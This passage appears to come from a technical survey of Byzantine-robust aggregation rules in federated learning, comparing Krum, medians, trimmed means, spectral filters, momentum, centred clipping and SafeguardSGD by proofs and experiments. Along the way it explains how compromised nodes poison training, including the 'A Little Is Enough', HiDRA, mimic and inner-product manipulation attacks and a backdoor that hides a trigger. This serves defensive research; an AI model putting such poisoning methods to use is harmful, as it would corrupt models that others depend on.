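Blanchard and colleagues' own version was slower because it ran Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it had m updates. Its guarantee required n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, so with 100 nodes, 20 of them compromised, it could use at most 57 of the 80 honest updates. They suggested scoring the updates once and keeping the m with the lowest scores, but left open whether this was safe.

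*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The proof covers any f below half of n and any m up to n − f, and the guarantee is strongest at m = n − f. The paper counts one more neighbour per update than Blanchard and colleagues did. It also cites four earlier published comparisons, all of which found Multi-Krum more robust than Krum and faster to train.

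### Searching for the tightest group

Minimum-diameter averaging examines every group of n − f updates. It measures each group's diameter, the largest distance between any two members, and averages the updates in the group with the smallest diameter. Seven nodes form 21 groups of five. The honest group has a diameter of 0.5, the distance between D and E. Every other group contains at least one compromised update and has a diameter of at least 14, so the rule selects the honest group and outputs its average, (1.0, 1.0).

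*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares several rules by their worst possible error relative to the diameter of the honest updates. The limit it proves for minimum-diameter averaging is only twice the smallest that any rule could guarantee. But if 20 of 100 nodes are compromised, the method has to compare about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 80 updates. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected it because of this search and designed Krum as a substitute that needs far less computation.

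*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) approximates a similar search, for the group with the smallest variance. The server estimates the probability that each node is honest, uses these probabilities as weights in an average, and re-estimates them from the distances to that average. The method does not require knowing f. The paper reports consistently strong results on three image datasets with 20 nodes, up to nine of them compromised. However, its robustness proof covers the exact search, not the approximation, which starts from the plain average and is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

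The table compares the rules so far. Costs are for n nodes and d weights, without constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rule | What the server discards | Output in the example | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Nothing | (3.57, −2.14) | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | All but the middle of each coordinate | (1.1, 0.9) | nd |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | The extremes of each coordinate | (1.1, 0.9) | nd |
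| Geometric median | Nothing, but distant updates count for little | (1.06, 0.94) | nd per step |
| Krum | All nodes but one | (1.0, 1.0) | n²d |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | n − m nodes | (1.0, 1.0) | n²d |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | f nodes | (1.0, 1.0) | n²d, plus a search through every group |

For 100 nodes, n²d means computing 4,950 distances between pairs of updates. (Centred clipping, which shortens updates that lie far from a reference point, also limits influence without discarding nodes.)

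### Small shifts in many coordinates

Every rule in the table except the plain average withstands the crude attack with (10, −10). A more careful attacker can exploit the number of weights. The median in the example was off by 0.1 in each of two coordinates, so by Pythagoras's theorem its overall error was 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14. In general, an error of δ in each of d coordinates gives an overall error of δ√d, so an error of 0.1 per coordinate gives an overall error of 100 in a model with a million weights.

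In this example, 10 of 100 nodes are compromised and the model has a million weights. The true gradient is zero in every coordinate, and each honest value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The compromised nodes all send a vector of ones. About one honest value in six is above 1, so no single coordinate looks suspicious. The table shows approximately how far the attack shifts each rule's output.

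| Rule | Shift per coordinate | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 100 |
| Geometric median | 0.11 | 110 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 90 | 0.11 | 110 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.125 | 125 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 140 |
| Krum | 1 | 1,000 |

All the robust rules do worse than the plain average here. The trimmed mean removes 20 honest values from a typical coordinate and none of the false ones, which then make up 10 of the remaining 80 values instead of 10 of 100. Krum chooses a compromised update. Two honest updates are about 1,414 apart because of their noise, and so are an honest and a compromised one, but the compromised updates are at distance zero from one another and therefore get the lowest scores.

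A single round of this attack does no more harm than noise, which alone would put the average of the 90 honest updates about 105 away from the true gradient. But the attacker can push in the same direction every round, while noise changes direction.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers a server that can assume only that the honest updates have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If a fraction ε of the nodes is compromised, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can be as large as about σ√(εd) for updates with d coordinates, while the best possible rules keep it to about σ√ε. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives the same gap of √d. Yin and colleagues had left the best possible dependence on d open in 2018.

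*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error of the median and the trimmed mean without an explicit factor of d, the number of coordinates. But the bounds are relative to the variance of the honest updates summed over all coordinates, which itself grows with d. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) shows that a guarantee based on the largest variance in any one direction can be tighter by a factor of √d.

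The number of nodes also limits the gap, because n vectors can differ from their average in at most n − 1 independent directions. The total variance is therefore at most n − 1 times the largest variance in one direction. Accordingly, in Farhadkhani and colleagues' results for coordinate-wise rules, the penalty for dimension is the smaller of √d and 2√(n − f). For 100 nodes, ten of them compromised, and a million weights, √d is 1,000 but 2√90 is about 19. The √d problem is therefore most serious in networks with very many nodes.

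### Filtering along the direction of greatest variance

The vector of ones is hard to notice in any single coordinate, but it stands out in the direction that combines all of them. Measured along that direction, the honest updates lie within a few units of zero, and the compromised ones all lie at 1,000. Spectral filters search for such a direction:

1. Compute the average of the updates and their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
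2. Find the direction in which the updates vary most, called the dominant eigenvector of the matrix. The variance in that direction is the largest eigenvalue.
3. If this variance is below a threshold, stop and output the average.
4. Otherwise, remove the updates that lie farthest from the average in that direction, and return to step 1.

An attacker cannot shift the average far without raising the variance. If a fraction ε of the nodes send updates that lie a distance D from the honest average in one direction, they shift the overall average by εD and add about εD² to the variance in that direction. A server that keeps the variance below V therefore keeps D below about √(V/ε) and the shift below about √(εV), regardless of the number of weights.

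For the seven nodes, the greatest variance is about 41, along the line from the honest group to (10, −10). Removing F lowers it to 28, and removing G as well lowers it to 0.026. The server then averages the five honest updates and gets (1.0, 1.0). In the network of 100 nodes, the attack produces a variance of about 90,000. The honest updates have a total variance of a million spread over 89 directions, or about 11,000 in each, so the attack is still easy to detect.

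The server has to find a new direction after each removal, because an attacker can place different nodes in different directions. Some versions reduce the weight of outlying updates instead of removing them. Others remove each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the average, so only the farthest is certain to be removed. In the seven-node example, the server would remove both F and G. But because F and G have pulled the average far from the honest group, each honest node would also have about a 40% chance of removal, and the server would lose about two honest updates on average. The total distances on the two sides of an average are always equal, so when the two groups are clearly separated, the first pass removes about as many honest updates as compromised ones.

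The main obstacle is the size of the covariance matrix. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) calls these filters impractical for large models because the matrix has d² entries. A model with a million weights would need a trillion entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Practical versions therefore split the updates into chunks of perhaps 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately.

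Chunking brings back the problem that spectral filters were meant to solve. A model with 262,144 weights has 263 such chunks. An attacker who stays just below the threshold in every chunk can shift the whole model about 16 times (√263) as far as they could by attacking one chunk. In 2024, Sarthak Choudhary, Aashish Kolluri and Prateek Saxena published HiDRA, an attack that exploits this weakness.

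*SpectralKrum* (2025) avoids large matrices in another way. The server uses its past outputs to learn a small set of directions in which honest training usually moves. It runs Krum on the updates' components in those directions and rejects updates whose components outside them are too large. This works only if the past outputs were mostly sound, so the server first discards those with the largest and smallest lengths.

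### A faster spectral filter

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, a spectral filter that needs neither chunks nor a preset threshold. It multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which compresses d numbers to about 100 × ln d (about 1,250 for 262,144 weights) while roughly preserving the distances between updates. The server looks for outliers among these short vectors, then averages the full-length updates of the remaining nodes. The running time is proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors.

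Instead of using a threshold, RandEigen checks whether the largest variance has stopped changing between passes. It also stops after 2εn passes, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain. The server does not need to know how much honest updates normally vary, which is hard to learn without clean data, but it still has to estimate ε.

Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first rule with both a running time close to nd and an error bound that does not depend on d. Yihe Dong, Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li had already published a nearly linear-time method for the underlying statistical problem in 2019.

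The image experiments used 100 nodes and models with about 262,000 weights. RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for a chunked spectral filter and less than 0.01 seconds for plain averaging. RandEigen's speedup over the chunked filter grows with chunk size, from about 15 times at 1,000 coordinates per chunk to more than 300 times at about 9,000.

RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds with 20 nodes on BERT, a language model with about 134 million weights. This is less time than it took on the image models, although the server would have had about 100 times as many numbers to process if it aggregated all of BERT's weights. That would be inconsistent with a running time proportional to nd, so the BERT figure is not a reliable basis for estimating the running time on large models.

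The table shows the accuracy of the trained models, with 20% of the nodes compromised in the HiDRA columns.

| Task | No attack, plain average | HiDRA, plain average | HiDRA, chunked filter | HiDRA, RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences (BERT) | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

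Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The chunked filters did about as well as RandEigen against most attacks other than HiDRA, so the strongest evidence for RandEigen is its resistance to HiDRA. But HiDRA was built to place updates just below a fixed threshold, and RandEigen has none. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of HiDRA they tested is tailored too closely to such thresholds. An attack designed against RandEigen would be a harder test. The comparison also left out the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum, so it does not show whether RandEigen protects a model better than those simpler rules.

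The proof for RandEigen assumes that at most one node in twelve is compromised, and that dropping any small group of honest updates would barely move the honest average. In the experiments, RandEigen kept working until about a third of the nodes were compromised. However, the minimum number of remaining updates, (1 − 5ε)n, falls to zero when 20% of nodes are compromised, so this minimum no longer protects honest nodes.

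The guarantee is also weak. It limits the expected error to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the widest direction. This limit is 116 standard deviations when one node in twelve is compromised and about 900 when one in a hundred is. A rule should not become less accurate when fewer nodes are compromised, so the true error is probably far below this limit.

In small networks, the coordinate-wise median has a better guarantee than RandEigen, whose proven limit on error is lower only in networks of several thousand nodes. If eight of 96 nodes are compromised, 48 values in each coordinate lie on the far side of the median from the honest average. At least 40 of those are honest, so the median's error in that coordinate is at most √(96/40) = 1.55 honest standard deviations. The honest variance summed over all coordinates is at most 95 times the variance in the direction where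 honest updates vary most. The median's total error is therefore at most 1.55 × √95, or about 15, standard deviations in that direction, for a model of any size.

Lee and colleagues also warn that limiting the error in each round may not stop every attack, because an attacker might bias each update only slightly and still achieve a harmful result over the course of training.

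## How the error of a filtered average is bounded

An aggregation rule may come close to the honest average on one set of updates and fail badly on another. Allouah and colleagues therefore introduced a measure, now standard, that covers every possible set of updates. It compares a rule's error with how much the honest updates differ from one another, because the average is harder to locate when the updates are widely scattered.

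### The definition

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the updates and F(x₁, …, xₙ) the rule's output. Take any set S of n − f nodes, and let x̄ be the average of their updates. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every such set S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the nodes i in S).

The squared distance from the output to the average of S is at most the variance within S multiplied by the robustness coefficient κ. With κ = 4/9, for example, the error is at most two-thirds of the standard deviation of the honest values.

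In the earlier example with seven nodes, the five honest updates had an average of (1.0, 1.0) and a variance of 0.04. The coordinate-wise median gave (1.1, 0.9), a squared error of 0.02, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.5. For the plain average the ratio is about 410, and larger false updates can increase it without limit, so no finite κ bounds it.

The bound has to hold for every set of n − f nodes because the server does not know which set is honest (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025, *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*). In the seven-node example, suppose D and E were the compromised nodes, and F and G had honestly sent (10, −10). The honest average would then be (4.62, −3.40), and the median's squared error would be 30.9. But the honest variance would be 48.3, so the ratio would be only 0.64. The definition allows a large error when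 the honest nodes disagree widely.

If the inequality holds for one value of κ, it also holds for any larger value. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a rule's coefficient as the smallest κ that satisfies the inequality, which is the highest ratio that any choice of updates and set S can produce.

### Two cases the server cannot tell apart

Suppose a network has 17 nodes, of which at most four are compromised. Thirteen nodes report 0 and four report 1.

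In the first case, the 13 nodes reporting 0 are honest. Their variance is zero, so a robust rule must output exactly 0.

In the second case, the four nodes reporting 1 are honest, and four of the nodes reporting 0 are compromised. The honest reports are nine 0s and four 1s, with an average of 4/13 and a variance of 36/169. The server receives the same 17 numbers as before, so it outputs 0 again. Its squared error is (4/13)² = 16/169, which is 4/9 of the variance, so no rule can have a coefficient below 4/9 in this network.

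The same calculation for any n and f gives a lower bound of f/(n − 2f). With 17 nodes, the bound is 0.07 for one compromised node, 0.44 for four and 8 for eight.

No κ satisfies the definition when f = n/2. For example, if five of the ten thermometers read 20 °C and the other five read 30 °C, each half has zero variance, so the output would have to equal both 20 °C and 30 °C.

This argument applies to rules that use only the reports. A server with clean data of its own might be able to tell the two cases apart. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) leaves methods that use such data out of its analysis because servers often have none.

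### Coefficients of the common rules

Allouah and colleagues derived coefficients for four rules. The table gives the formulas without their constant factors, then the values for 17 nodes, four of them compromised.

| Rule | Formula without constant | Value without constant | Proven value with constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.64 | 3.85 |
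| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.44 | 8.67 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 2.09 | 8.35 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 2.09 | 8.35 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Krum has a slightly worse guarantee than the two medians when constants are included, because its constant is 6 and theirs is 4. Without the constants, Krum's guarantee appears better. All the values increase with the share of compromised nodes. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists a proven value for Krum of 8 when 20% of nodes are compromised and 18 when 40% are, while the lower bound rises from 0.33 to 2.

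The proven values are upper limits, and the true coefficients may be much lower. Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put Krum's coefficient in this network between 1.6 and 8.42, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 13, between 1.78 and 5.35. The ranges overlap, so these proofs do not establish which of the two has the better worst case.

Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the medians as an open problem, but a short calculation gives the coefficient for the trimmed mean. Raising a false value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the most damaging upward attack places all four false values above every honest one. The rule then removes those four and the four lowest honest values, and averages the remaining nine honest values.

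Suppose the average of these nine exceeds the honest average by Δ. The average of the four lowest must then be 9Δ/4 below the honest average, since deviations from an average sum to zero. The honest variance is therefore at least (9Δ² + 4 × (9Δ/4)²)/13 = 9Δ²/4, so Δ² is at most 4/9 of the variance. A downward attack gives the same bound, and summing the bound over the coordinates extends it to vectors. The trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly 4/9, the lowest that any rule can have.

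The same reasoning gives exactly 1.6 for the coordinate-wise median. The median's worst case is therefore no worse than Krum's and better than that of Multi-Krum with m = 13, although the formulas without constants suggest that it is worse than Krum's.

A low coefficient does not ensure an accurate model. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 17 nodes, four of them compromised, and gave each node a very different mix of digits. With no attack, averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

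| Rule | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Geometric median | 58% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% |
| Krum | 10% |

The trimmed mean has the best possible coefficient κ, but its accuracy was less than half that of the geometric median. One reason is that κ describes the worst possible updates, and a particular attack on a particular model produces different ones. κ also bounds only the size of the error, and an error that points against the honest gradient does more harm than an equally large one in another direction. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain why an extra processing step made the trimmed mean more accurate in practice, even though its coefficient already had the best possible order.

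### From one round to a trained model

The coefficient limits the error in one round. To extend the limit to a whole training run, Allouah and colleagues consider honest nodes that compute each gradient on all their data. The server applies the rule and moves the model with a learning rate of 1/L. After T rounds, it returns the model from the round in which the rule's output was shortest. Their theorem states that

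‖∇ℓ(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\*)/T.

- ℓ is the average loss of the honest nodes, and ∇ℓ is its gradient.
- w₀ is the starting model and ŵ is the one that the server returns.
- ℓ\* is the lowest value that the loss can approach, so ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\* is the initial gap.
- L limits how fast the gradient can change: moving the model by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr.
- G² is the largest variance that the honest nodes' gradients can have at any model.

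Where the gradient is zero, the loss is flat to first order. In a neural network, this is not necessarily the lowest point.

The proof tracks the honest loss from round to round. Let g be the average honest gradient in a round and R the rule's output.

1. The limit on how fast the gradient changes ensures that the loss falls by at least (‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²)/2L. (If this number is negative, the loss may rise.)
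2. Robustness ensures that ‖R − g‖² is at most κG².
3. Combining the two, ‖g‖² is at most κG² plus 2L times the fall in loss during that round.
4. Over all rounds, the loss cannot fall by more than the initial gap. The average of ‖g‖² over the T rounds is therefore at most κG² + 2L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\*)/T.

The theorem has larger constants than step 4 because the server must choose one model without knowing the true gradients. The published proof mistakenly treats the gradient at the chosen model as equal to the rule's output, but the two can differ by up to √κ × G. Allowing for this difference raises the theorem's bound to 10κG² + 8L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ\*)/T. The bound in step 4 is unaffected.

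Suppose κ = 4/9, G = 0.5, L = 10 and the initial gap is 2. By step 4, the average squared gradient is at most 0.111 + 0.040 = 0.151 after 1,000 rounds and 0.111 + 0.004 = 0.115 after 10,000. Further training shrinks only the second term. If the honest gradients always agreed, G would be zero, and the bound would be 0.040 after 1,000 rounds and 0.004 after 10,000, approaching zero as training continued. This holds for any rule with a finite κ, however large.

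Nodes usually compute gradients on small random samples of their data, which adds noise with variance σ². Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis to this case. They also let the honest gradients differ by an amount that grows with the overall gradient, at a rate set by a constant B. This matters because a fixed limit G excludes even least-squares regression, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues observed in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023).

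Ruan and colleagues found that the error left after long training is proportional to κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) if κB² is sufficiently below 1. They also constructed problems and rules for which an error of this order is unavoidable. Noise therefore also leaves a permanent error unless the nodes average their gradients over time.

The theorem concerns only the loss on honest nodes' data, so it does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might train a network of cameras to miss anyone wearing a particular badge. If no honest camera has pictures of that badge, the flaw does not affect the honest loss, and its gradient can be zero while the backdoor remains. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such targeted attacks from their analysis.

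The theorem also requires the server to apply the rule. A compromised server could ignore every update and send the nodes an arbitrary model.

### Guessing the number of compromised nodes

Chen and colleagues distinguish the true number, f, from the number the rule is designed to withstand, f̂, because the designer has to guess f.

If f̂ is too low, the guarantee can disappear. When the trimmed mean removes too few values, a false one stays in the average, as with the thermometers. If the honest nodes all report 0 and the compromised ones all report 1, the output is still above 0 after this trimming. The honest variance is zero, so no κ satisfies the definition. Chen and colleagues also constructed a training problem in which the compromised nodes send ever larger values and the model's error grows without limit at any fixed learning rate.

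If f̂ is too high, the guarantee still holds but becomes weaker. Chen and colleagues proved that the coefficient is then at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 17 nodes, four of them compromised, this lower bound is 0.44 for f̂ = 4 and 1.6 for f̂ = 8. Trimming eight values from each end of 17 leaves only the median, whose coefficient equals the lower bound of 1.6. Using the median doesn't require a guess of f, but its guarantee is only as strong as that of a trimmed mean with the highest possible guess.

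Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 16 nodes. The compromised nodes sent random noise. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models.

| f̂ | None compromised, similar data | None compromised, very different data | Four compromised, similar data | Four compromised, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
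| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

With four compromised nodes, lowering f̂ from 4 to 3 reduced performance by 50 percentage points when the nodes held similar data and by 43 when their data were very different. Setting f̂ too high reduced performance much less, especially when the data were similar.

When the nodes had very different data and f̂ = 4, the model was more accurate with four compromised nodes than with none. This is probably because random noise often falls at the extremes, where the rule removes it. The rule then discards about four of the 12 honest values in each coordinate, compared with eight of 16 when every node is honest. Less extreme values from an attacker would not have this effect.

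Chen and colleagues recommend keeping f̂ as close to f as possible without going below it. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports the same trade-off for two newer rules, but suggests setting f̂ to the highest number of compromised nodes a rule can withstand, which would be seven for the 16 nodes in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Compared with a correct guess, this setting lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when the nodes held similar data. When their data were very different, the drop was 11 points with four compromised nodes and 22 with none.

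## Using past rounds to expose small, persistent deviations

The gradient noise that can leave a permanent error in the trained model also helps an attacker hide. A false update well within the spread of honest updates looks ordinary in any single round. If the attacker's updates deviate in the same direction every round, their effect builds up while the honest noise mostly cancels.

### Attacks inside the honest spread

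Early attacks made large changes to the model and assumed that the attacker could see every honest update. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attack can succeed with small changes and without seeing the honest updates. With 20% of the nodes compromised, the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 by 50%, and no defence of the time detected it.

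Suppose ten nodes train a model with one weight, and honest gradients have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Four compromised nodes each send the honest average minus 0.3, which is closer to that average than about three-quarters of honest values are. The false values lower the plain average by 0.12, less than a third of its noise of 0.41. But over 1,000 rounds, the shifts add up to 120 and the noise to only about 13. Trimming makes the problem worse, as it did against the vector of ones in the earlier example.

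The honest gradient grows as the weight moves away from its best value, so the weight drifts only until that gradient cancels the shift of 0.12. If the gradient grows by 1 per unit of distance, the weight ends up 0.12 away from its best value, but if the loss is flatter and the gradient grows by only 0.01 per unit, it ends up 12 away.

A rule's output can also be close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way, as *Fall of Empires* (2019) demonstrated for Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Suppose five honest nodes send −1.0, −0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5, which average 0.2, and two compromised nodes send −0.5. The median of all seven is −0.4, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Yet the median is only 0.6 from the honest average, less than the honest standard deviation of 0.88, and one honest value is lower than both false ones. The paper's name for this is inner-product manipulation,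 because the inner product of two vectors is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The attack is easiest late in training, when the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the mimic attack, in which every compromised node copies the updates of one honest node. Each copy is plausible because an honest node computed the original. With 25 nodes, five of them compromised, the copied node's updates get 24% of the weight in an average instead of the 5% they would have among the 20 honest nodes. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits in such a network.

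| Rule | Similar data | Very different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

The attack did little harm when the nodes held similar data, because their updates were then about equally good. When their data differed, the plain average did best, because the other rules favour typical updates, and the copies make one node's update look typical. Checking past rounds does not expose the copies either, since they match an honest node's updates throughout.

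### Why the server needs a history for each node

Consider two networks of 100 nodes, each training one weight. In the first, every node is honest, and each gradient is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, depending on which picture the node samples. The true gradient is 1.

In the second network, 80 honest nodes always send 0, and the true gradient is 0. The other 20 nodes are compromised. Each round, the attacker draws a random number that follows the same distribution as the count of 10s in the first network, usually between 4 and 16, and has that many compromised nodes send 10. (A draw above 20 would be very rare.)

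A server that ignores which node sent which value receives the same kind of list from both networks, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them, no matter how many rounds it sees. A server that keeps a record for each node can easily tell the networks apart. After 100 rounds, every node in the first network has sent the value 10 about ten times, while in the second, 20 nodes have sent it about 50 times each and the other 80 have never sent it.

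Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). They call a training method permutation-invariant if shuffling the nodes' identities separately in each round never changes the result. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds its minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the fraction of compromised nodes, σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. In a large enough network, this excess remains however long training lasts. The theorem applies to Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median.

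It also applies to some methods that use past rounds. Server momentum, for example, is a running average of the server's own outputs, which carry no node labels, so the method is still permutation-invariant. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* accordingly finds that server momentum can speed up training but cannot lower the error that the aggregation rule leaves.

Keeping a history for each node requires stable identities. If an attacker could compromise a different set of nodes each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which suits fixed cameras or weather stations better than phones.

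### Averaging each node's gradients over time

With local momentum, the history is kept on the nodes. Each honest node i starts with mᵢ = 0, and in every round it computes a new gradient gᵢ and updates

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.

It then sends mᵢ to the server in place of gᵢ. With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. Independent noise partly cancels in this average. After enough rounds, its standard deviation falls to about √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times its original value, while a constant shift keeps its full size.

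| β | Noise in an honest update | A shift of 0.3, in standard deviations of that noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 4.2 |

A compromised node can ignore the momentum formula and send any vector. But at β = 0.99, it has to reduce its shift from 0.3 to about 0.02 to remain as inconspicuous as it was without momentum. Momentum narrows the spread of the honest nodes' vectors, which reduces the error that a robust rule can make, but it does not identify the compromised nodes.

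Learning is slower because the running average includes gradients from older versions of the model, which are useful only if the model has not moved far since. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tie β to the learning rate. They prove that, ignoring constants, the average squared gradient after T rounds is at most about √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), which approaches zero as training continues. For 25 nodes, five of them compromised, 1/n + δ is 0.24, compared with 0.04 when every node is honest. By this bound, training takes about six times as many rounds under attack. Adding nodes without changing the compromised fraction δ shrinks only the 1/n term.

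This bound assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 honest nodes to separate the effect of noise from the effect of differences in data. When the nodes held similar data and computed each gradient from a single image, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging unless momentum was used, in which case they did about as well. When the nodes held very different data and used 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference. These results match their theory that local momentum removes the permanent error caused by noise but not the permanent error caused by differences in data.

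Local momentum also requires each node to store a vector as long as the model and to take part regularly, which burdens small devices that connect only occasionally. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* therefore keeps the momentum on the server. On CIFAR-10, with 40 nodes and up to 12 compromised, its method reached a higher peak accuracy than the local-momentum methods tested. However, the tests did not include "A Little Is Enough", one of the attacks that local momentum is meant to counter.

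### Limiting each update's distance from a reference

Momentum makes honest updates more alike, but the server still needs a robust rule to combine them. Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping for this purpose. It uses a reference vector v, normally the previous round's output, and a radius τ:

1. For each node, compute the difference between its update and v.
2. If the difference is longer than τ, shorten it to length τ without changing its direction.
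3. Average the differences over all n nodes and add the result to v.

A single node can therefore pull the output by at most τ/n, whatever it sends. In the earlier example with seven updates, if v = (0.9, 0.9) and τ = 0.5, the five honest updates lie within 0.5 of v, so the server leaves them unchanged. It shortens the differences for F and G from 14.2 to 0.5. The output is (1.06, 0.86), close to the honest average of (1.0, 1.0).

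With a poor reference such as v = (0, 0), the server would shorten the honest differences too and reach only (0.35, 0.15). Repeating the three steps brings the output closer, but one pass per round was often enough in the experiments.

The radius τ is harder to choose. If it is too small, the output lags behind the honest updates, and if it is too large, the compromised nodes regain their influence. The right value depends on the honest spread, which the server does not know. In 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues left choosing τ automatically as an open problem. With a fixed radius, centred clipping also has no finite robustness coefficient κ, because a finite κ requires the server to output exactly the honest update when all honest updates are identical, and clipping may stop short of it.

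The proof for centred clipping covers networks with at most 10% of nodes compromised. At 10%, the guarantee allows an error of 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers went well beyond this limit, compromising 11 of 25 nodes for inner-product manipulation and five for the other attacks. With local momentum, centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Without momentum, it lost a lot of accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, as the other rules did. That fits the theorem, because centred clipping takes its reference from past outputs, which aren't labelled by node.

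### Adding up each node's deviations

SafeguardSGD keeps the history on the server and uses it to evict nodes. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, divide training into short windows and, separately, into long ones. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For each node, add the new update to two running sums, one for the current short window and one for the current long window.
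2. For each window, pick a reference node whose sum lies within a set threshold of the sums of more than half the nodes.
3. Evict every node whose sum, in either window, is more than twice the threshold away from the reference.
4. Average the updates of the remaining nodes and move the model.

When a window ends, its sums start again from zero.

Suppose, as before, that honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 and compromised nodes shift their values by 0.3. After ten rounds, the noise in a node's sum is typically about 3.2 and the accumulated shift is 3, so the two are hard to tell apart. The shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the noise grows only with its square root. After 100 rounds, the noise is typically about 10 and the shift is 30. After 400 rounds, they are about 20 and 120. The short window has a lower threshold and catches strong attacks sooner, while the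 long one can expose weaker shifts. An attacker can still stay below both thresholds, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the effect on training is then small, as long as fewer than half the nodes are compromised.

They tested SafeguardSGD on CIFAR-10 with ten nodes, four of them compromised. Training on the honest nodes alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Krum |
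|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on false labels | 92.4% | 83.1% | 31.9% | 83.2% |
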